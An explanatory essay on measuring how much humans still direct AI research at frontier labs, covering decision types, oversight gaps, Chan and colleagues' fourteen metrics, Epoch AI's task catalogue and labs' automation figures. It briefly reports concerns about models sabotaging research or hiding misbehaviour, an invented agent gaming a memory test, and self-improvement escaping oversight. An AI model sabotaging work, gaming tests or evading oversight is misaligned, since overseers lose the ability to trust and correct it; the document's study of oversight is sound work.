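# How much of AI research direction humans still choose, and how it can be measured

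## What does it mean for people to choose the direction of AI research?

AI research, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the work of producing new and more capable AI models. For most of the field's history, people did every step. In the past two years, these companies have handed a growing share of the work to their own models, which work as agents. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and a computing cluster, and may run for hours before anyone checks on it. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and development that produces new AI systems.

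The direction of AI research is set by decisions about what to study, which experiments to run, how to judge the results, and what to scale up or drop. The rest of the work is labour. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

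Three kinds of decisions set the direction of AI research. Agenda-setting means choosing which problems a lab or team works on and how to divide people and computing power among them. Experiment choice means deciding what to try next on a given problem. Evaluation of results means deciding what counts as success and whether a result is sound enough to build on. The rest of the work is execution, which includes writing code, assembling data, starting runs and drawing graphs.

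### One project, from proposal to verdict

Published accounts of the research cycle differ more in detail than in order. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has six: decide, design, build, run, analyse, and communicate. Although "decide" comes first in that list, deciding continues after a project starts, as an invented example shows.

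Suppose a lab's agents do well on short jobs but tend to forget instructions given at the start of jobs that last several hours. A researcher proposes rewarding the agents during training for keeping written notes and rereading them. The proposal already reflects an agenda-setting decision, because the researcher could have spent the week on a dozen other faults.

The proposal now competes with many others. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In the invented lab, a research lead compares nine proposals and keeps three, including the note-keeping idea (agenda-setting). The lead then finds the project two weeks on 500 processors, and another team has to wait. This is also agenda-setting, and the most powerful part of it, because the project can't go ahead without computing power.

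To turn the idea into experiments, the team decides what size of model to use, how large to make the reward, and whether to train an otherwise identical model without notes for comparison (experiment choice). To judge whether the remedy worked, it picks a test of 200 long jobs and agrees that a fall in forgotten instructions from 30 to 20 per cent would justify going on. This is evaluation of results, although no result exists yet, and it is easy to miss because it takes ten minutes. People or agents then spend several days on execution, writing the reward code, collecting the long jobs, fixing bugs and starting the runs.

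On the third day, one run becomes unstable. Restarting it from an earlier point is a repair, which is part of execution, but abandoning it and giving its processors to a variant that looks more promising is experiment choice. Chan and colleagues note that overseeing large training runs involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions, so the person or AI system watching the run tends to make this kind of decision.

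When the runs finish, the share of forgotten instructions has dropped to 18 per cent. But the agents now take 40 per cent longer, and in some transcripts an agent copies the instruction into its notes and then ignores it, which the test counts as remembering. Somebody has to decide whether the drop to 18 per cent is a real improvement (evaluation of results). If the results don't settle that, somebody has to choose a follow-up experiment that would (experiment choice), and the process repeats.

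Eventually the lab either builds the method into the training of its next large model or drops it. This involves deciding both whether the finding is sound enough to build on (evaluation of results) and whether the method deserves a place in a very expensive training run ahead of competing methods (agenda-setting). People often treat these as a single decision. Epoch AI includes deciding whether to scale up a training recipe among the tasks that require "taste", researchers' word for skill at telling which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

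### Why doing the work and directing it can come apart

Suppose the note-keeping project took 400 hours, 12 of them spent on decisions. A model could do the other 97 per cent of the work without directing any of it, or direct the whole project by doing only those 12 hours. We therefore can't tell who directs a project from the share of work AI does. Anthropic makes a similar point when it imagines that its models never acquire good taste. In that scenario, people would spend most of their time on direction, which the company puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, and models would do the rest.

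The split is possible because people can set a goal and a measure of success before a model starts. Anthropic, for example, tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. However well the model does, it has no part in choosing speed as the goal. More generally, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

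People can also make some of the three kinds of direction decision and leave the others to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and designed every experiment. Anthropic calls direction-setting the only meaningful role a human played, but "direction" there covers only the agenda and the standard of success, not the choice of experiments.

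The reverse arrangement, in which a model directs and people execute, needs very little technology. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and others in 2025, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. A lab could use such a system to rank its proposals and have human engineers build the top ones. A busy research lead who simply takes the three proposals the model scores highest has transferred authority to it, even without intending to. A lab can also hand this decision to a model that makes it badly, because autonomy depends on how people set things up.

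A model can also take both halves. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and reviews it. People set part of the agenda in its focused mode by supplying a code template on a specific topic, but they supply no template in its open-ended mode. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, so this is modest evidence about the quality of the system's choices, but better evidence that a model can carry out every stage of the research cycle.

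OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. Fortune (2026) described that system as one that could set its own research questions, which would move AI from carrying out research tasks to choosing research directions.

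The line between execution and experiment choice is partly a matter of convention. A model that is speeding up a piece of code chooses which change to try next, and it does this dozens of times an hour. If every such choice counts as direction, models have been directing research for some time. But if only choices about whole projects count, a researcher can claim to direct work in which a model made every choice within the project. Feng and colleagues leave a similar question open, which is where the boundary lies between long-term and short-term planning. A sensible rule is to count a choice as direction if choosing differently would have changed what the lab learned or built, not just how soon. Under this rule, restarting the unstable run was execution, but abandoning it was direction.

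### Four roles in a decision

"A person decided" can describe very different events, even for a single decision such as whether to build the note-keeping method into the next large model.

The researcher may make the decision herself. She reads the transcripts, notices the copying and weighs the slower running time, perhaps with a model fetching numbers for her. Or she may choose among options a model drew up: scale up now, run a larger test, or drop the idea. If the model left out repairing the faulty test, nobody will consider it unless she thinks of it herself. She may instead approve or reject a model's two-page recommendation to scale up. How much her veto is worth depends on whether she could have found the copying problem from what she had in front of her. Or the agent may add the method to the training run, and she may learn of it afterwards from a line in a weekly report. She can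 still reverse the decision, but the lab loses whatever it has spent by then.

These roles have precedents in the work of Feng and colleagues, who sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can ask for changes, but may have no means of taking control. Chan and colleagues instead propose asking lab staff, about each high-stakes decision, whether AI generated the options that people chose from and whether people adopted the AI's recommendation without significant modification.

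In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the "user" is whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, because agents now give work to other agents. Inside a lab, a log that records the user's approval at every step could therefore describe a chain of models approving one another's work. Only a person's role counts as human direction of research.

The same person can have different roles in one project. The lead in the invented lab might set the agenda alone, pick experiments from a model's shortlist, and approve a model's interpretation of the results. Three kinds of decision and four roles give twelve combinations, and many of them could fit a lab's claim that people are in charge.

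### Oversight, and the gap

Choosing a direction is not the same as knowing what happens along the way. Chan and colleagues use "oversight" for the latter, with a definition in two parts: an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by checking AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve it, which takes in expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. A lab may achieve less than its capacity allows, out of thrift or negligence. Hence

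oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

Suppose agents in the invented lab produce 50 analyses a week that need a careful human reading. The staff have the time and skill to read 35, but with a deadline coming they read 20. Demand is 50, capacity is 35, and the gap between demand and actual reading is 30. Hiring more readers would raise capacity, but the gap would shrink only if people then read more analyses. Real oversight has no unit as convenient as the number of analyses read. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand without fixing its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for safety.

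Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can give researchers more time to check work, though they may spend that time making models more capable instead. Agents also leave extensive logs, and a lab can monitor an agent continuously, which would be unacceptable with an employee. But agents produce more work to check, and produce it faster. Labs may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed, hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more.

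A person can direct research without overseeing it. The lead who picked the note-keeping project, and never heard that the test counted copying as remembering, set the agenda but had little oversight of what followed. An auditor who read every transcript would have oversight without setting the agenda. Direction and oversight overlap most in the evaluation of results, where good decisions depend on understanding the work. Even if humans still choose the direction of a lab's research, it matters how many of them do. Chan and colleagues warn that with radically fewer researchers, a handful of people under few checks could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities.

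### Why anyone wants to measure it

Part of the demand for measuring how much people still choose comes from forecasts of recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems designing and building their own successors, each more capable than the last. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was used directly in such forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central finding as capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Whether such a trend continues depends partly on whether people or AI systems make the decisions. Anthropic sketches one future in which development is largely automatic but people still set research directions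 and judge results, and another in which AI systems build their successors by themselves. The time people need to make decisions limits the pace in the first future, and computing power limits it in the second.

Others want the measurement because they fear losing control. In Anthropic's account of the second future, the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors, and people would understand it less and less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement without oversight is something "we must avoid". Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, expects the labs' own plans to lead there. She thinks people will end up studying the results of experiments that AIs conducted and reviewing the reports, so that at best they approve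 the work and at worst they only hear about it afterwards.

The labs offer assurances that outsiders have little means to test. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though it has begun to publish some figures of its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and where computing power goes. OpenAI gave the broadest assurance that same month, saying that its people still choose the aims of its research, pick which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This assurance addresses agenda-setting and the evaluation of results more than the choice of experiments in between. It also leaves unclear how much people contribute to these decisions, because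 the verbs OpenAI uses ("set", "judge" and "decide") apply equally to a researcher who works out the answer herself and one who signs off on a model's recommendation.

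## What ways of measuring it have been proposed?

Most of the evidence about AI research automation has come from benchmarks, which give a model a fixed task and score the result. Benchmarks suit software engineering, where a program either passes its checks or fails them. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks cover much less of the rest of research, such as generating and ranking ideas. A benchmark also measures only what a model can do under test conditions, so a high score for picking research ideas wouldn't show whether a lab lets the model pick them.

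In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their work. They thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than generating ideas. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the evidence was still insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that it depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

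Two proposals followed in the next six months. In March, Chan and colleagues listed fourteen things a company could record about its own research. In June, Epoch AI published its catalogue of research tasks, with a rating of how far AI automates each one.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues sort their metrics into four groups by data source. Experimental metrics come from controlled tests, survey-based metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from monitoring research as it happens, and organisational metrics from a company's records and policies. Chan and colleagues also rate each metric for feasibility (how easily a company could collect the data) and sensitivity (how much the data would reveal).

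| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on tests of AI research tasks | High | Low |
| | 2. Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on such tests | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 3. How often oversight systems catch a model told to subvert research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
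| | 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey-based | 6. Staff views on their use of AI and how much it speeds them up | High | Low |
| | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | 8. How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
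| | 10. Incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | 12. How a company divides computing power among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| | 13. Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | 14. What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

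The metrics are meant to measure more than who directs research. Chan and colleagues want to track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the state of oversight, and they expect to need several metrics for each. Metrics 3, 4 and 10 concern the risk that a model subverts the research it works on, for instance by sabotaging experiments or hiding its misbehaviour.

Several of the other metrics are relevant to direction, though they weren't designed to measure it. Metric 2 compares AI working alone with mixed teams that follow rules fixed in advance. Under these rules, the person might review the AI's output, redirect its approach, supply context or take over part of the task. If a lab allowed the person only to redirect the AI, the gap between the mixed teams and the AI alone would estimate how much human direction improves the results. It would not measure how much direction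 people provide, since they could make every decision in a lab without improving the results. The gap would also depend on the choice of people and tasks. Chan and colleagues expect ambiguous, long-running problems to favour mixed teams and well-defined ones to favour AI alone.

Metric 6 is a staff survey. Researchers would estimate how much AI speeds up each kind of task, say how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague, and describe how their daily work has changed over recent months. Their answers to the last question could show that they now choose less of the research direction, if they have noticed the change. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may fail to report gains from automating a task once they stop thinking of it as part of their job. Similarly, a researcher who stopped choosing her own experiments a year ago may not think to mention it.

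For Metric 9, a company would sample AI-generated work, including analyses of experimental data, and record who reviewed it, what defects they found and how long the defects took to surface. This matters for the evaluation of results, because a person who relies on a faulty analysis isn't really judging the experiment. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and one may surface long after publication. Poor choices of experiment are even harder to identify, because nobody sees the results of the experiments that the lab passed over.

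### A questionnaire for high-stakes decisions

Metric 7 comes closest to measuring who directs research. A company would survey its researchers about AI's part in decisions such as setting research priorities, starting or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power among teams, and deploying a model. Most of these decisions are agenda-setting, and scaling up a run also involves evaluating results. For each decision or category of decision, researchers would tick every statement that applies. The right-hand column below relates the statements to the roles a person can have in a decision, from making it to hearing about it afterwards.

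| Statement in the survey | What a tick suggests about the person's role |
|---|---|
| "AI generated initial options/proposals that humans chose from" | The person chose, but from a model's list |
| "AI provided analysis or data synthesis that informed the decision" | The person may have made the decision, relying on a model's reading of the evidence |
| "AI drafted decision memos or documentation" | Unclear, because the model may have written up a person's decision or framed one that was still open |
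| "AI made recommendations that were adopted without significant modification" | The person approved |
| "AI flagged risks or concerns that changed the decision" | A model altered the outcome, perhaps only by catching a mistake |

After the statements, the researcher would rate how crucial the AI system's involvement was overall, on a graded scale with room for comments, and say what kind of oversight people exercised over the system.

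In the invented lab from the previous section, a model has written a two-page memo recommending that the lab build the note-keeping method into its next large model, and the research lead has agreed. When she completes the form, she ticks the statements about analysis, memos and recommendations, and rates the model's involvement at four out of five. Under oversight, she writes that she read the memo and looked at the main graph. An outsider would learn from this form that a model did most of the thinking and that a person approved its recommendation after reading two pages. That is far more than they would learn from being told only that people decide what to scale up.

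The lead never heard that the test counted copying an instruction as remembering it, so the form would still leave out that flaw. It also wouldn't show whether she would have agreed just as readily to a memo recommending the opposite. To investigate that, the lab would need more than one form. With several hundred, it could calculate an acceptance rate, the share of a model's proposals that people approve without significant change, and see whether the lead ever rejects one.

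Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into approvals that companies already require for major decisions, such as training runs. The person who authorises a run would answer the questions as part of authorising it. This improves on an annual questionnaire because the decision is fresh in the person's mind, the answers refer to one dated event, and the survey covers every run that needs a sign-off. However, people in a hurry to start a run will rush through the questions.

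A bigger problem is that many decisions about direction have no sign-off. When the lead kept three proposals out of nine, those three needed computing power and therefore somebody's approval, but the six she dropped left no paperwork. Much of agenda-setting is rejecting proposals, so a model that screened them out before she saw them could greatly affect the agenda without appearing on any form. Only expensive experiments need permission, so most choices of experiment have no sign-off either.

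Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate. Collecting answers is fairly simple, but each company would have to settle which decisions count as high-stakes and how to assess AI's involvement in them. This rating seems inconsistent with their advice to companies, which lists the metric among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight. They most likely mean that only a rough version would be easy to produce.

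They rate its sensitivity as high because the answers would probably expose a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. No other metric in the set combines such low feasibility with such high sensitivity, so the most direct evidence about research direction is also among the least likely to become public. They suggest confidential reporting to governments as one way around this.

The answers would also be subjective, and Chan and colleagues think researchers could have reputational reasons to understate AI's role. A research lead's standing, and presumably her salary, depends on her judgement, so she has little to gain from recording that a model supplied it. Understating AI's role would make human direction look stronger than it is.

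### What AI systems may do without asking

Metric 14 covers a company's policy on human review of its AI systems' actions, while Metric 7 covers practice. The company would list actions the systems might take, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or accessing sensitive data. For each action, it would state the default level of human review, which could be none, and record notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate to high because a lab that lets agents into its systems must already make decisions about permissions. The lab would still have to collect those decisions from different teams and keep the list up to date.

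A permission list limits what a model can commit the lab to by itself. If agents need approval for any run on more than 50 processors, and staff enforce the rule, then no agent has started a larger run alone. But agents may still make every choice that doesn't need approval. Suppose the invented lab lets agents start runs on up to eight processors without review. Over a weekend, an agent tries forty versions of the note-keeping reward, and on Monday it brings the best one to the research lead with a request for 500 processors. She controls the large run, as the permission list indicates, but the agent narrowed forty versions to the one she considers, and all of that work falls under "no review required".

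The entries are also actions, and an action can come long after the decision behind it. A lab could require a human to launch every run while a model picked all of them, which would look like tight control on paper. Chan and colleagues describe the related problem that written permissions may not match practice, since staff may grant exceptions easily or give approval as a formality. They add that a company needs less oversight of a system that is much more reliable than people, even where the system acts alone. That is a fair point about safety, but a model that chooses the experiments is directing the work however reliable it is.

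Detailed lists could reveal weak points in a company's security, so Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity as moderate to high, depending on the level of detail. They consider a summary such as "AI systems cannot autonomously modify production code" less risky to share. Even a summary could be useful to outsiders. For example, a line stating whether an AI system may start a large training run without a person's approval would be easy to understand, and a change from one year to the next would be hard to explain away.

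### Where researchers' time goes

For Metric 8, software that probably uses AI itself would monitor each researcher's screen throughout the day and sort the activity into categories. Some categories would cover ordinary research work, such as writing code, designing experiments and formulating hypotheses, analysing results, reading papers and attending meetings. Others would cover working with AI, such as directing coding assistants and reviewing their output. The company would then report the mean and median share of time spent in each category. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from ordinary research work to working with AI as strong evidence of automation.

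The share of people's time spent on decisions can be misleading evidence of how much they direct research. The note-keeping project took 400 hours, including 12 hours of decisions. If people did all the work, decisions took up 3 per cent of their time. If agents did everything except the decisions and people spent 60 hours reviewing that work, the same 12 hours would be 17 per cent of a human total of 72. The share would be more than five times as large, even though people made the same decisions with the same care. Hours would be a better guide than percentages here. If the 12 hours fell to 2, people might have begun approving instead of choosing, although they might also have become quicker with a model's help.

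The categories have other problems as a measure of direction. There is one for designing experiments but none for choosing which problems to work on, and most of the time spent on that choice would be logged under meetings. "Prompting or directing AI coding assistants" would cover both a researcher who specifies every setting of an experiment and one who tells an agent to find something interesting to try. The software would log the same minutes for both, even though the second has handed over much more of the direction.

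Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the software would miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the office. It would also not measure mental effort, since an hour of reviewing AI output can be harder than an hour of writing code. They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate, partly because employees may object to the tracking, and its sensitivity as low to moderate.

### Headcount, computing power and spending

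The organisational figures are easier to obtain, partly because companies already keep most of them. Outsiders can estimate some from public sources. But the figures are weaker evidence, because each can change for reasons unrelated to who chooses the research direction.

Metric 11 is the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team, and some measure of how their performance varies. A lab that gets the same research from fewer people has probably automated part of it. But Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could hold steady or rise for as long as research depends on something only people do, such as high-level research direction (their example). A lab could therefore have a large staff even if AI does nearly all the labour, or if models make many of the decisions and the staff mainly review.

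Among the possible measures of performance for this metric, Chan and colleagues include the computing budget that each researcher controls. They mean it as a rough guide to productivity, but it could be more informative about research direction than the headcount itself. A researcher with no computing power can't start much, so the budgets would show how many people share in setting the agenda. If ten people controlled most of a lab's computing budget one year and three did the next, humans would still choose the direction, but control would be much more concentrated.

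Metric 12 tracks how a company divides its computing power among several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers, and internal inference, which means running models for the company's own use, including as coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than the computing power that serves customers, the company is probably automating its research and not just getting bigger. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to label the jobs on a computing cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents. Feasibility is moderate to high, and sensitivity is high. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for initial training, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure.

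Such a breakdown shows what computing power is used for, but not who chose to use it that way. To fill this gap, a lab could also label each experiment by whether a person or a model proposed it. This would take little effort and would turn an indirect measure of automation into a fairly direct measure of who chooses experiments.

Metric 13, the capital share, is computing's share of research spending:

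capital share = (computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100.

The capital share is the percentage of a lab's total spending, including labour, computing and other costs, that goes to computing. As machines take over work from people, money should move from salaries to computing, raising the share. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as high because companies already keep these accounts, but they warn that the share can also rise because of bigger training runs, price changes or waste. Suppose a lab spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on everything else, for a capital share of 80 per cent. The next year its leaders approve one enormous training run, computing costs reach $1.8 billion, and the share rises to 90 per cent. The share rose even though the same people made the same kinds of decisions in both years, including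 the decision to approve the training run, which was the largest of the second year.

### A catalogue of research tasks

Epoch AI's catalogue grew out of its three compilers' criticism of forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. They say forecasters tend to extend trends that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that models can complete. They call this "streetlighting", after the habit of searching wherever the light is good. A list of everything that AI research involves would show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score does and doesn't cover.

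The model for the list is O\*NET, a United States government database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks and skills. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. It is far too coarse for AI research. It lists only fifteen tasks for the closest occupation, computer and information research scientist, and the first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

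The new catalogue divides its sixty-odd tasks into six phases, from Decide to Communicate, and groups the tasks in each phase into subcategories. The Run phase, for example, has three subcategories: keeping large clusters healthy, keeping models available to users, and monitoring training and evaluation runs, which includes catching problems and recovering the run.

Some decisions about direction fall outside the Decide phase. Choosing how to test an idea plausibly belongs to Design, and judging whether a result is sound belongs to Analyze. Even monitoring, part of the Run phase, can involve direction, as when somebody abandons an unstable run. A company might therefore accurately report little automation in the Decide phase, where the agenda is set, while models made most of the other decisions about direction.

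The compilers rated every task from 0 to 5 according to how far they think current AI systems automate it, and set out the tasks and ratings in a companion document. The scale describes both what the AI does and what is left for people to do:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | "adds nothing" | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Is "occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups" | The same work as before, in the same way |
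| 2, assists | Brings "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task" | "mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| 3, collaborates | Does "large chunks under close human direction" | "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
| 4, leads | Completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5, autonomous | Works "end to end" | Little or nothing |

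For an execution task, such as writing code, moving from a rating of 3 to 4 saves researchers time. For a decision task, it changes who decides, because people still make the decisions at 3 but supervise and approve them at 4. If the task is "decide whether to scale up this training recipe", a rating of 4 means that a model works out the answer and a person accepts or corrects it.

The scale is less exact within level 4. A rater could reasonably give a 4 both to a research lead who course-corrects by reworking half of a model's proposals and to one who approves all of them. The questionnaire for high-stakes decisions would distinguish the two, because only the second lead would regularly tick the box for recommendations adopted without significant modification. The task ratings are also the opinions of three researchers outside the labs about AI systems in general, so they can't show how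 any one company divides decisions between humans and AI.

The compilers suggest applying the list to real data. Researchers could report how much AI helps with each task, or a lab could sort its internal usage logs into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". The second category may be the most useful part of the proposal for measuring direction. If its share of the logs doubled within six months, models would be playing a larger part in choosing experiments, whatever the company's permission list allowed. The lab would have to include its agents' working records as well as people's typed requests, because an agent midway through a long job often chooses its next experiment without being asked.

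### How the unit changes the answer

Given a list of tasks and a rating for each, one can calculate the share of AI research that AI leads. Anthropic has since published a snapshot of how much of its own research and development AI leads. Any such figure depends heavily on the unit used, as a hypothetical lab with 100 tasks shows.

Ninety of the tasks are execution, and AI leads 80 of them. Nine are experiment choices, and AI leads 3. The last task is setting the agenda, which people do without AI. Suppose also that the 3 experiments AI chose use 60 per cent of the lab's computing power for experiments.

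| What is counted | Total | Led by AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| Execution tasks | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| Decisions about direction | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Agenda-setting | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Computing power for experiments | 100% | 60% | 60% |

All five shares are correct. To impress investors, a company could announce that AI leads 83 per cent of its research tasks. To reassure a regulator, it could report that people make 70 per cent of the decisions about direction and set the whole agenda. Someone worried about losing control might cite the 60 per cent figure, arguing that an experiment matters roughly in proportion to the resources the lab commits to it.

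Even the 60 per cent is open to dispute. People chose the problem that the three experiments address, and presumably approved the budget, so they could be said to direct all of the computing power. They could also be said to direct only 40 per cent of it, because a model chose the experiments that used the rest. A single percentage can't describe both who set the agenda and who chose the experiments.

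The shares also depend on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose it counts setting the agenda as ten tasks instead of one, such as choosing problems, assigning staff and dividing up computing power, and people lead all ten. The list now has 109 tasks. AI's share of the total drops from 83 to 76 per cent, and its share of the decisions about direction drops from 30 to 16 per cent (3 out of 19), even though nothing in the lab has changed.

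Epoch AI had to make choices of this kind when compiling its tasks. It split a task whenever the parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and it divided tasks that need taste more finely because people disagree about when AI will manage those. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means that the weight of tasks that need taste in any overall share depends partly on how much people disagree about when AI will manage them.

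An overall share can also barely change when the most important shift happens. If AI took over agenda-setting in the original version of the lab, its share of all tasks would rise from 83 to 84 per cent, which could be mistaken for noise. Chan and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. AI could automate nearly every task while a single human activity, such as providing high-level research direction, still limited progress. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

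A simple remedy is to report the three kinds of decision separately, giving the number of decisions of each kind and the computing power they commit. Companies would still have to judge what counts as one decision. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may make such judgements differently, so comparing or adding up their figures could mislead. A company that kept its definitions consistent could still track its own trend.

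Fixed definitions can become outdated, though, as the work itself changes. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and its catalogue a first attempt, and it expects new tasks to appear and some old ones to become unnecessary. For instance, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems may have other ways of passing findings to one another. If a lab stopped writing memos for this reason, AI's rating on memo-writing would no longer be informative, and people might lose one of the main ways they follow the research.

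The catalogue's most serious caveat, given in a footnote, is that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A task list based on how people work now would then "completely miss the action". Today an experiment is a distinct piece of work with a purpose, a budget and a result. If a model instead made thousands of small adjustments to its successor and kept whatever worked, a lab might struggle to count the decisions involved, and so to work out what share of them people had made.

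## What do the labs' own figures show?

OpenAI used Epoch AI's catalogue to sort the work of its agents in a snapshot published on 6 September 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic used Epoch AI's rating scale to estimate how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, now leads. Both companies mainly wanted to show how far automation has gone. Their figures measure tasks, running time and text, so outsiders have to infer from them how much people still decide.

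Two earlier Anthropic publications come closer to that question, though neither is about AI researchers alone. One is a 2025 staff survey, and the other is a June 2026 study of who makes the decisions when people write software with Claude.

### What Anthropic's staff kept for themselves in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length, publishing the results as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of their work. Some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. Even so, most staff seem to have stayed closely involved in what Claude did.

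Interviewees consistently said they didn't use Claude for high-level or strategic thinking, or for design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. They gave it work that was easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or dull. On average, people said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44 per cent of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and one engineer was less inclined to use Claude for more exciting tasks.

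The boundary therefore reflected people's preferences as well as the model's limits. Researchers who like choosing experiments may keep choosing them even after a model can do it well, at least until a colleague who lets the model choose gets results faster.

Many interviewees already called the boundary a moving target. In the six months before the survey, designing and planning code grew from 1 to 10 per cent of what staff did with Claude Code, the company's tool for programming with agents. The 10 per cent is a share of the tool's use, not of the company's design decisions. Respondents reported their smallest productivity gains in design and planning.

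One engineer compared the change to learning to trust Google Maps. The engineer first used it only on unfamiliar routes, then on routes that were familiar except for the last mile, and now uses it on the daily commute and takes whatever detour it suggests. The engineer still picks the destination but accepts the software's route, assuming it "considered all options". A researcher with the same habits could keep setting the agenda but stop choosing the experiments, and still feel as much in charge of the project as before.

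A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that only an experienced person would have recognised it as a problem. A less experienced colleague would have had the same power to reject it but probably wouldn't have used it.

The survey is now mainly useful as a starting point. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and the respondents included both researchers and people who build products.

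### Twenty-six per cent

Anthropic's 2026 measure is the R&D Automation Index. Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher on Epoch AI's scale, and none was at level 5 ("autonomous").

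Therefore, more than 64 per cent of the work was at exactly level 3 and less than 10 per cent was below it. The scale defines level 3 as work where people still make the decisions, and level 4 ("leads") as work where they supervise, correct and approve. Taken at face value, the figures mean that people made the decisions in roughly three-quarters of the work and mostly reviewed Claude's output in the rest. The reliability of this reading depends on how Anthropic listed the tasks, rated them and added them up.

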